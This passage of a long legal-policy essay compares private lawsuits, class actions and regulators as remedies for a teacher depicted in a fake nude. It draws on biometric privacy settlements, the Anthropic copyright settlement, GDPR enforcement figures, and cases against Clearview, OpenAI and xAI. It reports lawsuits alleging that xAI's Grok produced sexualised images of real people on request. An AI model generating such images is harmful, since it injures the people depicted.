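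The *Cox* ruling offers another test of whether the threat of damages speeds up removal, because it reduced that threat for copyright notices and left the ownership claim and the procedure unchanged. If copyright removals slow down over the next year or two, fear of damages accounted for much of their speed. If they still take about a day, the threat mattered less than it seemed, and the platforms' established systems may account for most of the speed. If the FTC sues its first platform under the Take It Down Act, a similar comparison will be possible between how quickly other platforms remove pictures before and after the suit.

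## Who can sue and whether it is worth it

If a platform ignores the teacher's removal request, she can report it to the FTC but cannot sue, because the Take It Down Act gives her no claim. If a law let her sue, her case would not depend on the agency's priorities, but she would still need standing, and somebody would have to think the case worth its cost. Illinois and Texas offer an unusually close comparison because they adopted similar biometric privacy rules but gave different people the power to enforce them.

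### Face scans in Illinois and Texas

Illinois and Texas both require companies to inform people and get their consent before collecting biometric identifiers, which are measurements of the body such as a fingerprint or the geometry of a face. In Illinois, "any person aggrieved" may sue under *740 ILCS 14/20* for $1,000 if the violation was negligent and $5,000 if it was intentional or reckless, or for actual damages if they are higher. The winner can also recover legal fees. In Texas, only the attorney general can sue, for a civil penalty of up to $25,000 per violation, which goes to the state.

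Illinois courts made standing easy to establish. The amusement park company Six Flags took a 14-year-old boy's thumbprint for his season pass, and his mother sued because it had not obtained written consent. Six Flags argued that he had suffered no harm. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), the state's supreme court held that the violation of his rights under the statute was enough for a lawsuit.

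Federal courts also require a concrete injury. In December 2018 a federal judge in Chicago dismissed a suit over the face templates that Google Photos had made from people's pictures, because the plaintiffs had not shown such an injury. They sued again in state court, and in 2022 Google agreed to pay $100 million.

The main settlements in the two states were these:

| Company | Who sued | First suit | Settlement | What affected people received |
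|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook (Illinois) | A class of users | 2015 | $650 million, approved in 2021 | About $397 for each person who claimed, from 2022 |
| Google (Illinois) | A class of people in Google Photos | 2016 | $100 million, agreed in 2022 | About $95 for each person who claimed |
| Clearview AI (mainly Illinois) | A class of people whose photos it had scraped | 2020 | A 23% stake in the company, worth about $52 million, approved in 2025 | Nothing until the stake produces cash |
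| Meta (Texas) | The attorney general | 2022 | $1.4 billion over five years, agreed in 2024 | No individual payments announced |

The Illinois law has led to hundreds of lawsuits, according to NBC5 Chicago's *Here's a Look at Settlements Stemming From Illinois' Biometric Privacy Act*. The Texas Attorney General's Office calls the Meta case the first lawsuit under the Texas law. JURIST's *Meta agrees to $1.4B settlement with Texas* (2024) dates that law to 2001, while the law firm Hunton dates it to 2009. On either date, Texas went more than a decade without suing under it.

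Illinois passed its law in 2008, but lawyers began to use it widely only around 2015. The first class settlement came in December 2016, when the tanning salon chain L.A. Tan agreed to pay $1.5 million. That first settlement took about eight years, compared with at least 15 in Texas.

The states differ in more than private enforcement. Illinois requires written consent and a public schedule for deleting the data, so companies can violate its law more easily. Texas has more than twice as many people as Illinois. It also sued Meta under its deceptive practices law (George and Newman 2024), which gave it a second source of penalties. Texas sued after Facebook had settled in Illinois, so its lawyers could build on a case that private plaintiffs had spent years fighting. Facebook had also switched off its face recognition system in November 2021, three months before Texas sued.

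Based on 2020 census populations, the Facebook settlement came to about $51 per Illinois resident and the Meta settlement to about $48 per Texas resident. The two routes cost the company nearly the same per resident, but only the Illinois money went to the people whose faces it had scanned. When Texas settled, the attorney general's office did not say where the money would go, according to The Texas Tribune (2024).

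### Who the Anthropic settlement paid

Copyright law also offers statutory damages, but only to some owners. In 2024 a group of authors sued Anthropic over its use of pirate libraries, from which it had downloaded about seven million books, according to JURIST's *US federal judge certifies class action against Anthropic over AI training piracy* (2025). In July 2026 a judge gave final approval to a $1.5 billion settlement covering 482,460 works, or about $3,109 per work.

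Owners had claimed 440,490 of those works by April. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) puts the amount left for each claimed work at $3,127, after about $122 million in legal fees, expenses and other costs. If the author's publishing contract is still in force, the publisher normally takes half, leaving the author about $1,560. The Anthropic Copyright Settlement website gave the week of November 23, 2026, as the probable date of the first payments, which would be about 70% of each award. That date is 27 months after the authors sued.

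The class excluded unregistered books. An author owns the copyright in a book without registering it, but American law generally allows statutory damages only if the owner registered the work before the infringement or within three months of publication. Registration within five years of publication also creates a presumption that the copyright is valid. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) explains that the class's registration requirements let every class member use the registration as evidence and claim statutory damages. Without those requirements, the court might have faced hundreds of thousands of separate disputes about ownership and loss.

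Owners of unregistered books keep their claims, but each would have to prove what the copying cost them. That might be the price of one book or a licence fee, and few lawyers would sue for either. Some authors lost the money because somebody else failed to register their books. Writer Beware quotes one whose former publisher had not registered three of the author's books and would still take half the payment for the two it had. The seven million downloads included duplicates, so they do not show how many authors the rule left out.

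Anthropic's lawyers had argued that the authors did not need a class action because statutory damages are "designed to give litigation value to each individual case", according to the Daily Journal. They range from $750 per work for ordinary infringement to $150,000 for wilful infringement. An author who expected the maximum might well sue alone, but few could count on it, and the judge noted that $750 is the most common award.

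The teacher's colleague has almost certainly not registered the staff photo. Registering it now would let the colleague sue, but only for actual losses and any profits the user made. The colleague would recover next to nothing, because nobody lost a sale of the photo and the user made no profit. A copyright claim may still get the picture removed.

### Famous faces and European awards

Publicity rights claims bring large awards when the claimant can show what a licence would have cost. In 2015 a federal jury in Chicago ordered the owner of a supermarket chain to pay Michael Jordan $8.9 million for an advertisement that congratulated him above a coupon for steak. Bette Midler won $400,000 over Ford's imitation of her voice. The teacher has no comparable licensing contracts to show a jury.

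Some states set minimum damages to help people in her position. In California the minimum is $750, if the user put her likeness to commercial use. The loser also pays the winner's legal fees, so she could owe far more than $750 if she sued and lost.

Claimants under European data protection law need not be famous or show commercial use, but awards are usually small. In 2024, in a case about a Facebook user whose details had been scraped by strangers, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that losing control of one's data can itself be a harm and suggested that about €100 could be enough compensation. In 2025 the EU's General Court ordered the European Commission to pay a German man €400 because his IP address had been sent to Meta in the United States.

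A fake nude does much more harm than either of those breaches. In the Russmedia case, a Romanian court initially awarded €7,000 for a false sexual advertisement. Even that would pay for only a short lawsuit, although in many European countries the loser must cover part of the winner's costs. The Dutch foundation Offlimits avoided this problem by seeking a court order instead of damages.

### Private suits against the makers of image tools

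Several people have sued xAI despite these obstacles. One of the first was Ashley St. Clair, an influencer and the mother of one of Elon Musk's children. C.A. Goldberg's *Filed* (2026), a note from her law firm, reports that she sued in a New York state court on January 15 and that the case moved to federal court almost immediately. Her lawyer called xAI "a public nuisance and a not reasonably safe product" in a statement carried by Newsday.

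xAI sued her in Texas, claiming that she had broken its terms of service by suing in New York. In April her lawyers called this "jurisdictional bullying", according to Law360's *St. Clair v. X.AI Holdings Corp* (2026). The terms matter because X has required users since November 2024 to bring their claims in northern Texas. A victim who accepted them may face a second lawsuit in a distant court before any judge considers the images.

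The most advanced case is a proposed class action in San José, California, which began with one woman's complaint in January. KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026) describes four plaintiffs. Three are X users who found altered images of themselves in the first days of the year, and the fourth says her father used Grok to sexualise pictures of her as a child.

xAI argued that the three users had accepted the Texas clause by clicking "Got it" on a notice and continuing to use X. It also wanted the case paused during related criminal proceedings. In September the judge refused both requests, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. He had already let the plaintiffs use pseudonyms because he considered their fear of retaliation reasonable (Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says* covers that ruling).

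The teacher was poorly placed to claim that xAI had deceived her because she was not a customer, but that helps her here. If she has no X account, she never agreed to sue in Texas.

Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, the founder of MuslimGirl.com, sued xAI and X in California on November 18. She alleges that Grok posted pictures of her in bikinis and lingerie and without her hijab when users asked for them. Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) reports that she seeks $1,500 to $50,000 per violation under a California statute on sexual deepfakes, or up to $250,000 if the companies acted with malice.

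That statute largely concerns nudity and sexual conduct, so xAI can argue that it doesn't cover pictures in swimwear. Her other claims, including defective design and emotional distress, don't depend on what the statute covers. She argues that Section 230 doesn't protect xAI because a user's prompt only requests an image and Grok creates it.

None of the rulings in San José decided whether Section 230 protects xAI. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit's *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) held that a company has no right to an immediate appeal when a trial judge denies it Section 230 immunity. If the San José judge rejects the defence, xAI will probably have to hand over internal documents and prepare for trial before an appeals court considers it. That prospect raises the amount a company might pay to settle.

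Minnesota's ban on undressing tools gives victims a more direct claim. It lets them sue for damages and carries civil penalties of up to $500,000, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). The law took effect on August 1. In September a federal judge refused xAI's request to block it, finding that the public interest tipped "steeply in favor of the State", as quoted in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). On October 2 an appeals court paused enforcement in a one-sentence order that gave no explanation.

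Smaller companies are harder to sue. In October 2025 a clinic at Yale Law School sued the operator of the undressing app ClothOff on behalf of a New Jersey teenager whose classmates had used it on her photographs. The company was registered in the British Virgin Islands, and the lawyers believed the people running it were in Belarus. Serving papers on such a defendant can take months, and collecting a judgment may be impossible.

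xAI has also sued one of its own users. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, reports that the company accuses a South Carolina man of using Grok to make child sexual abuse material. A company can search its own records to find a user and has the money to pursue him. The teacher has neither advantage.

### What a lawsuit would cost the teacher

Suppose again, with invented numbers, that the user owns $10,000 and the teacher has a one in ten chance of finding him. Looking for him costs her $5,000 in legal fees, and winning a judgment costs another $15,000. A court would award her $50,000. A suit against the company behind the generator costs $200,000 and has a 30% chance of success. A class action with 100,000 members would cost $5 million, and each member would receive the California minimum of $1,500.

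| | The user | The company, sued by her alone | The company, sued by a class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cost | $5,000, then $15,000 if she finds him | $200,000 | $5 million |
| Award | $50,000 | $50,000 | $150 million in total |
| What the defendant can pay | $10,000 | All of it | All of it |
| Chance of success | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| Expected result | A loss of $5,500 | A loss of $185,000 | A gain of $40 million, before dividing it with the lawyers |

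Finding the user would not help her, because she would then spend $15,000 to collect $10,000. A larger award would not change that.

A rule that made the losing company pay her legal fees would help, but probably not enough. If A is the award, C the legal cost and p the chance of winning, she and her lawyer together break even only if p(A + C) is at least C. That requires an 80% chance of winning with a $50,000 award, or about 44% with the $250,000 award available for malice. A lawyer might take a strong case against xAI on those terms, but not a doubtful one.

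A lawyer who took a quarter of the class award would expect about $11 million from a $5 million investment. The teacher would risk nothing and receive $1,125 if the class won, but she would need to know which company's tool made the picture. Grok posted its images from its own account, so its victims can usually identify the tool. If the user made the picture with another tool and she had only a 50% chance of tracing it, a claim against the tool's maker would be worth half as much. If he ran a free model at home, she might have no company to sue.

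A class of people shown in fake nudes would also be harder to form than the classes against Facebook and Anthropic. Facebook ran the same software on everyone's photographs, and registration numbers identified the books in the Anthropic case. For the Grok images, a court might have to decide for each person whether the picture was sexual, whether she was recognisable, and whether she had consented.

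### Who gains from class actions

Critics say that class actions mainly enrich lawyers. In the Facebook case, the lawyers received $97.5 million, while each person who claimed got about $397. The lawyers who sued Anthropic first asked for $300 million and later for $187.5 million. The judge awarded them $101.6 million, which she calculated was 3.75 times what they would have earned at their normal rates. That is about $2,950 an hour, including the hours they expected to work until February 2027.

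Those sums are large for each lawyer, but the authors and publishers keep about 92% of the Anthropic fund, and Facebook users kept about 85% of theirs before other expenses. Owners had claimed 91.3% of the eligible works by April, while Writer Beware cites estimates that fewer than 10% of people usually take part in class settlements.

The Clearview settlement is harder to defend. The company, which sells a search engine for faces, could not afford a large cash payment, so the class took shares. The lawyers are due about 39% of the proceeds. More than 20 attorneys general objected, partly because the victims would profit if Clearview sold more of the searches they had complained about.

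Supporters of private suits reply that without them there is often no case. Texas had a law with much higher penalties than Illinois's but did not use it until 2022, after Facebook had been scanning faces for more than a decade. Only the attorney general could enforce the Texas law, while any affected person in Illinois could hire a lawyer who had a financial reason to take the case.

The reply is good, but it does not show that public enforcement must fail. Texas settled with Meta less than two and a half years after suing, while Facebook's users in Illinois waited about seven years for their money. In 2025 Texas also won $1.375 billion from Google over face data, location tracking and private browsing. Public enforcement can also involve private lawyers. The firm McKool Smith represented Texas against Meta, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Pay Record $1.4 Billion to End Texas Biometric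 Suit* (2024).

### Better tests of private enforcement

Product launches are better evidence than settlement totals of which law prevents more harm, because companies withhold features where they fear a lawsuit. When Google's Nest cameras gained face recognition in 2017, the feature was available in Texas but not in Illinois. In late 2025 Amazon withheld a similar feature for its Ring cameras in both states. Counting such decisions before and after the Texas suit against Meta would show whether one active attorney general can deter companies as much as hundreds of private suits.

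Illinois changed its biometric privacy law in August 2024 so that a company owes a person damages for only one violation, no matter how many times it scans her. If lawsuits fall sharply but companies still ask for consent, the smaller awards are enough to deter violations. If companies stop asking, they had been complying because of the larger awards.

California offers the best comparison of private and public enforcement against fake nudes. Since January 2026 both victims and public prosecutors have been able to sue under its statute on sexual deepfakes, so both kinds of case will use the same definition of the harm. The San José case should show whether victims can sue as a class, and Al-Khatahtbeh's should show whether one person can win enough for a lawyer to take the next case. Neither result will help the teacher much if her state, like most, has no comparable fixed sum, or if nobody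 can trace the tool.

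## Whether public authorities act and their orders hold

Only the attorney general could enforce the Texas face-scan law, and for more than a decade no attorney general did. Any legal category that relies on a public body carries the risk that the body will not act, and the teacher would face it whether she complained to a data protection authority, the FTC or the police. This risk is easiest to measure in data protection, because the GDPR has applied since 2018 and European authorities publish yearly figures, although they do not all count the same things.

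### How often a complaint ends in a fine

Between 2018 and 2023, 1.3% of cases before the EU's data protection authorities ended in a fine, according to noyb's *Data Protection Day* (2025). noyb, a Vienna group that brings GDPR cases on behalf of individuals, divided the number of fines by the number of complaints plus the investigations that authorities had started themselves. Slovakia had the highest rate, 6.84%, and the Netherlands the lowest, 0.03%. Ireland's was 0.26%.

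Newer figures allow a similar calculation for three countries in 2025. The numbers of fines come from the *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). The complaint numbers come from E+H's *Data Protection Supervision 2025* for Austria, TheStory.ie's *Data Protection Commission says 111 complaints that are at least five years* (2026) for Ireland, and the *Relazione sull'attività 2025* (2026) of the Italian authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (Garante), for Italy.

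| Country | Complaints | Fines | Total imposed | Fines per 100 complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 5,300 received | 58 | €146,000 | 1.1 |
| Ireland | 3,681 received | 4 | €530.8 million | 0.1 |
| Italy | 4,288 answered | 190 | €15 million | 4.4 |

These rates are rough, because fines often punish conduct that people complained about years earlier. They also depend heavily on what counts as a complaint. Italy's authority responded to another 145,846 less formal reports, and including them cuts its rate from 4.4 to 0.13. Ireland's regulator counted 16,160 "new cases" in 2025, a much broader category than complaints.

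A low rate of fines doesn't prove that an authority is failing. The teacher would rather have her picture erased than see a platform fined, and a complaint that ends in erasure produces no fine. The Garante took 506 corrective or punitive measures in 2025, well over twice its number of fines. Ireland's Data Protection Commission reported 163 amicable resolutions of cross-border cases in its *Annual Report 2025*.

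noyb answers that fines are what companies respond to. In its survey of data protection professionals, 67.4% said that a decision with a fine against their own company would push its managers towards compliance, and 61.5% said the same of fines against other organisations. That is useful evidence about motives, but noyb is not a neutral judge of how many fines there should be. By its own count, its cases produced almost 40% of the value of all GDPR fines up to 2023.

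It is unclear how much funding affects enforcement. The Dutch authority's budget grew by 62% in four years without a significant rise in fines, which suggests that will or priorities limited its enforcement. Evidence from Austria suggests that funding does matter. Complaints there more than doubled in two years, and noyb's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes a complaint to the European Commission that budget cuts were paralysing the Austrian authority.

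### How long a decision takes

Early in 2026 the Irish authority still had 616 open complaints from 2018 to 2023, including 111 from 2020 or earlier, TheStory.ie reports. Delays also affect cases that don't involve large technology companies. The inquiry that led to a €530 million fine for TikTok took about three and a half years, but one into the University of Limerick, which ended in December 2025 with a €98,000 fine, has a 2019 case number.

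noyb's own caseload tells a similar story. Five years after the GDPR took effect, authorities had not decided more than 85% of its 800 or so cases, according to noyb's *5 Years of the GDPR* (2023). At the end of 2025 it had 460 pending. Some of the delay comes from disputes between authorities. One group of complaints about Meta dated from May 25, 2018, the day the GDPR took effect. The European Data Protection Board told Ireland to investigate them further, Ireland challenged the instruction, and the EU's General Court rejected the challenge in January 2025.

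Des Hogan, who chairs the Irish authority, blames its backlog on an "unprecedented" 45% rise in new cases in 2025. He says in the Law Society of Ireland's *'Unprecedented' caseload for data watchdog* (2026) that many people now write their complaints with AI, which makes them longer and more complex. The authority concluded 12% more cases than the year before but still fell behind by more than 4,400. The rise in new cases explains why the queue is growing, but not why the authority has held some complaints since 2018.

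A new EU regulation will give authorities 15 months to finish a cross-border investigation, which they can extend by 12 months, according to McCann FitzGerald's *New Regulation to Streamline Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement*. Matheson's *New era for cross-border GDPR enforcement* explains that the regulation covers only cases that begin after April 2, 2027. Even under the new rules, the teacher could wait more than two years for a decision about a platform in Dublin.

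### What happens to the fines

European authorities imposed about €1.16 billion in fines in 2025, and Ireland and France accounted for 88% of that. Ireland has fined companies and public bodies €4.04 billion since 2018 but has collected about €20 million, or 0.5%, according to the Data Protection Commission's *Fines*. Meta paid €17 million of that in a single payment.

Irish law accounts for much of the gap. A fine becomes payable only when a court confirms it, and the authority cannot collect during an appeal. By April 2026 companies were appealing against €4.02 billion of the total. *Data Protection Commission owed over €4 billion in fines* (Foxe, 2026) reports the authority's statement that it considered none of the fines uncollectable and that many of the appeals depended on a case about WhatsApp. In February 2026 the EU's Court of Justice allowed WhatsApp's challenge to proceed and sent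 it back to a lower court. The fine at issue dates from August 2021.

Most of Ireland's fines are still undecided, so they do not count as orders that companies have defied. The problem does not come from data protection law itself, because Italy's data protection authority collected more than €37 million in 2025. That was over twice what it imposed that year, presumably because some of the money came from older fines.

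DLA Piper's *GDPR Fines and Data Breach Survey 2026* (2026) puts total GDPR fines since 2018 at €7.1 billion, and CMS (2026) puts them at €6.11 billion. Both rely on published fines, and some authorities don't publish theirs. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) cites an estimate that courts have annulled, or companies are contesting, nearly 40% of the €7.1 billion. That looks too low, since Ireland's appeals alone cover more than half of that total.

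Courts have already overturned some large fines. In March 2026 a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million fine on Amazon. The court largely agreed that Amazon had broken the law, but held that the authority had not assessed fault and proportionality before setting the penalty, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

### Clearview AI and the limits of a foreign order

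Clearview AI is the clearest example of a company that ignored its regulators. Authorities in five European countries ordered it to stop copying their residents' pictures from the internet for its face search engine and to delete those it already had.

| Country | Date | Fine | Later events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | February 2022 | €20 million | No known payment |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.5 million | Still before the courts |
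| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million | No known payment |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million | A further €5.2 million in 2023 for ignoring the order |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million | Up to €5.1 million more if it did not comply |

Clearview says that it has no offices or customers in the EU and that the GDPR does not apply to it. European authorities have no Clearview bank account to freeze, and American courts are unlikely to help because the uniform statute that most US states have adopted for recognising foreign money judgments excludes fines and other penalties. In response, the Dutch authority said it would look into holding the company's directors personally liable and warned Dutch organisations that using Clearview was illegal.

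Clearview did contest the British fine, and in October 2023 a tribunal ruled that the UK regulator had no jurisdiction. The tribunal accepted that the GDPR could apply to a company based abroad, but held that it did not cover Clearview's work for foreign police and security agencies, according to 11KBW's *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment*. The Upper Tribunal reversed that ruling in October 2025 and left the lower tribunal to decide whether Clearview had broken the law and should pay, according to RPC's *US-based Clearview AI is caught by the reach of UK data protection* (2026). Clearview then won permission to take the jurisdiction point to the Court of Appeal, the regulator notes in an update to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). Four and a half years after the fine, no court has ruled on the conduct that prompted it.

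Lawsuits in the United States, where Clearview is based, have achieved more. In 2022 the company settled an American Civil Liberties Union lawsuit under Illinois's biometric privacy law and agreed to stop selling its database to most private businesses across the United States. A later class action won its members a stake in the company. Clearview's location seems to explain the difference, because American plaintiffs could reach its assets and European authorities could not.

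In 2025 noyb turned to criminal law and filed a complaint against Clearview in Austria, where some data protection violations are crimes. Unlike a fine on the company, a prosecution could threaten managers who travel to Europe.

### Italy's orders against AI companies

The Garante has acted against AI services more often than any other European authority, and its quick provisional orders seem to have worked better than its fines.

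| Service | Order | Response | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika, a companion chatbot | Ban on using Italians' data, February 2023 | Its maker promised changes, and the Garante lifted the ban on conditions | €5 million in 2025 |
| ChatGPT | Temporary ban, March 2023 | OpenAI made changes within weeks | €15 million in 2024, annulled in 2026 |
| DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot | Ban, January 2025 | The companies behind it said EU law did not apply to them | None |
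| Clothoff, an undressing app | Provisional ban, October 2025 | No sign of compliance | None |

OpenAI had a strong reason to cooperate because it wanted Italian users. It published a privacy notice, let people refuse the use of their data for training and added an age check, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum. The ban on DeepSeek has kept its app out of Italian app stores, but it did not make the companies accept the Garante's authority. They did make binding commitments to Italy's competition authority, which enforces consumer law and had opened a case because DeepSeek did not warn users clearly that its answers could be false. The authority accepted the commitments and closed the case in January 2026. It had demanded less than the Garante, since a warning label is easier to promise than a change in how a company handles data.

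Clothoff, run by a British Virgin Islands company, had little to gain from cooperating. It is the most relevant of the four to the teacher's case, since an undressing app could have made the picture of her.

The fine on OpenAI failed because of the rule that puts one authority in charge of a company with an EU establishment. OpenAI had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022, so every national authority could investigate. On February 15, 2024, three weeks after the Garante opened formal proceedings, Ireland's authority recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as its only EU establishment. The Garante sent the continuing violations to Ireland and kept those it considered complete, including OpenAI's failure to report a data breach in March 2023.

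In March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the Garante's fine against OpenAI because the Garante should have sent Ireland the whole case. The judge relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, under which a case can move to a new lead authority until an authority takes a final decision. The Garante did not take its decision until November 2024. It argued that the opinion covered only continuing violations, but the judge pointed out that, according to the text, the question arose "mainly" in such cases, so the opinion could apply to others. She did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law.

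Legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga, whose analysis PPC Land summarises, see a gap in the ruling. It did not confirm that Ireland can punish what OpenAI did before it had an Irish establishment, so perhaps nobody can. They warn that a foreign company could launch first, then set up a subsidiary in the country of its choice and move every unfinished case there. The warning is plausible, but it rests on one first-instance judge's ruling. The 2023 ban had also led to changes in ChatGPT long before the court took up the fine, and the annulment did not undo them.

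### Ireland's agreement with X

Ireland's authority got its quickest result by going to court. X suspended the training of Grok on Europeans' posts within days of the authority's High Court application in August 2024, and in September it made the commitment permanent, which ended the case. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, this was the first time a lead authority had used this power in a case about AI.

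The undertaking covered only posts that X had processed between May 7 and August 1, 2024, and it brought no fine and no ruling on whether training on people's posts is lawful. In April 2025 the authority opened a full inquiry into X's use of Europeans' posts for AI training. By February 2026, when it began its inquiry into Grok's sexualised images, it had five large investigations of X under way, according to The Irish Times' *How Ireland's regulators are taking action against Big Tech* (2026). The undertaking came quickly because the authority used the urgent procedure and X was willing to settle. The Amsterdam foundation, a private party, used a similar procedure.

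### An American order withdrawn

The FTC can have the opposite problem from Ireland's. It settles cases quickly, but a later commission can undo the settlements. In September 2024 it announced actions against five companies under the name Operation AI Comply. Three of them ran old-fashioned schemes that promised easy income and now mentioned AI, according to Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr*. A fourth, DoNotPay, had advertised a "robot lawyer".

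The fifth company, Rytr, sold a writing assistant with a feature that generated customer reviews. The FTC said the feature invented details the user never supplied, and Rytr accepted an order barring it from selling such a service. Two Republican commissioners dissented. In December 2025 the agency set the order aside. Its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* cites a presidential order on AI and the White House's AI Action Plan, which had directed the agency to review its past orders for any that burdened AI innovation. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* calls this the first FTC action to carry out the plan.

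The FTC gave a legal reason as well as a political one. Christopher Mufarrige, the head of its consumer protection bureau, objected to condemning a service "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner". The 2024 dissents suggest that this view was sincere, and it has some merit where nobody has shown that a tool harmed anyone. But the makers of general image generators can now cite it. Their critics would reply that Grok caused actual harm, and that in the *Neovi* case over fraudulent cheques a court held a company liable for what its customers did with its service.

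The agency is still investigating AI companies. In October 2026 it confirmed it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Subpoenas are used to gather evidence and don't accuse anyone of breaking the law, so it is too early to say whether the investigation will lead to a case.

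### Who can put pressure on an authority

The FTC has five seats, and by law no more than three commissioners may belong to one party. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed its two Democrats. When the FTC withdrew the Rytr order it had two members, both Republicans, as Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025) notes. The agency now follows presidential priorities more closely. Consumer law has some protection against presidential influence because state attorneys general, most of them elected, have their own statutes and do not answer to the president, though they are political too.

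The GDPR requires data protection authorities to act with complete independence and bars governments from giving them instructions, but governments still fund them and appoint many of their members. noyb describes growing open interference with authorities and pressure to interpret the law in ways that suit business. In 2025 Ireland appointed Niamh Sweeney, who had spent nearly eight years at Meta, as one of its three data protection commissioners. noyb called her a "US big tech lobbyist", though her earlier job does not show how she will decide cases.

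European authorities also face pressure from abroad, mainly over the Digital Services Act. In December 2025 the US State Department imposed visa bans on Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner, and four campaigners, including the head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate. In September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X's court challenge to its €120 million fine under the act (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). A department official accused the European Commission of "regulatory overreach". The Commission answered that the EU had a "sovereign right" to make laws to protect its citizens and that it would defend the fine in court.

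There is no direct evidence that this pressure has slowed a case. The Commission opened its Grok investigation a month after the visa bans, and the investigation has not been long so far by the Commission's usual standards.

### Cases not opened, cases too slow, orders ignored

An authority's refusal to open a case matters most under consumer and criminal law, because the teacher usually cannot make the FTC, the police or a prosecutor act on her report. Under the GDPR she can challenge an authority that refuses to handle her complaint, and refusals do not always stand. The Belgian authority dismissed a complaint about a broadcaster's cookie banner on the grounds that noyb, not the person it represented, was really behind it. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board published a decision telling the authority to assess the complaint, according to McCann FitzGerald's *EDPB Decision Opens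 Floodgates to Activist Driven Complaints* (2026).

Data protection enforcement suffers most from delay, because authorities must consider every complaint, which creates backlogs, and cross-border cases need the agreement of several authorities. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) made no binding decisions on disputes in 2025, which it interprets as a sign that authorities now agree more easily. It could equally mean that they bring fewer contested cases. The EDPB's count of 572 final decisions in cross-border cases supports its interpretation, although many of those cases were probably minor.

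Regulators' orders fail most often against companies that have nothing to lose in the regulator's country, as with Clearview and perhaps Clothoff. This problem affects every legal category but weakens privacy law more, because European authorities so often deal with companies based elsewhere. The FTC has this problem less often with American firms. Twitter, now X, paid $150 million in 2022 for violating an earlier FTC order about its users' data.

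Criminal law has stronger tools against a company or person abroad when countries cooperate, as they did over CFAKE. A privacy authority could only have sent another order in that case. Italy's privacy authority is referring more cases to prosecutors. It sent them 65 in 2025, up from 16 the year before, and 54 of the 65 concerned intimate images that someone had shared or threatened to share. The authority received 854 reports about such images in 2025.

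Property law avoids all three problems when it works through private notices, but not when public authorities have to make the platforms comply, as under Denmark's proposal.

### Figures that would settle it

Annual totals of fines do not show whether an authority helped the person who complained. A better record would follow a sample of complaints about intimate images from the day each arrived, noting whether the image was removed, how long that took and who got it removed. Italy's 854 reports would be a good place to start. If the authorities published the same record for consumer complaints and police reports, readers could compare the categories directly.

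The new EU deadline makes it possible to test whether procedure or money causes delay. If cross-border cases finish much faster once it applies, while domestic cases in the same offices do not, the old procedure was the main cause. If the authorities miss the deadline, or meet it by closing complaints without investigating them, the backlog is due to a shortage of staff or unwillingness to act.

The appeals will decide whether companies have to pay Ireland's large fines. If the courts uphold most of them, collection will rise sharply, and the half of one percent collected so far will seem to reflect the timing of the appeals. If more fines end as Amazon's did, companies will learn that they benefit from delay. For the FTC, the best evidence would be what it does with its subpoenas and whether it sets aside other AI orders that no company has asked it to review.

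## How much abuse each category invites

Many of the delays that frustrate victims exist so that an accused person or company can answer first. The fastest routes postpone or skip that answer, so they also help people with something to hide. Suppose a local newspaper identifies the man who made the teacher's picture. He could use the same kind of copyright form that her colleague can use against him, falsely claiming that the newspaper copied its story from his blog and asking Google to drop the story from search results. Google might well do so without finding out who he was.

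### How many copyright notices are wrong

*Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) contains the most careful estimate so far and summarises a smaller one that Jennifer Urban and Laura Quilter published in 2006. Urban and Quilter read all 876 notices that an online archive, now called Lumen, had received between January 2002 and August 2005. Almost a third (31%) raised serious questions about the claim, such as whether copyright covered the material or whether the copying was fair use, the American exception for purposes such as criticism and parody. Nearly 10% left out something the statute requires. Goldman (2005), in *DMCA Online Safe Harbor Empirical Study by Urban and Quilter*, highlighted that 57% of the notices sent to Google tried to remove a competitor from its search results. Google supplied most of the notices, so the study provides little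 evidence about other companies.

Google received only 734 notices during the period of that study, according to CREATe, a British copyright research centre. By 2013 film studios and record companies were using software to find copies and report them. Lumen's archive for May to October 2013 held more than 108 million removal requests, 99.8% of them concerning Google's web search. Urban, Karaganis and Schofield drew a random sample of 1,826 and, with a team of trained law students, compared the work each sender claimed with the page the sender wanted removed.

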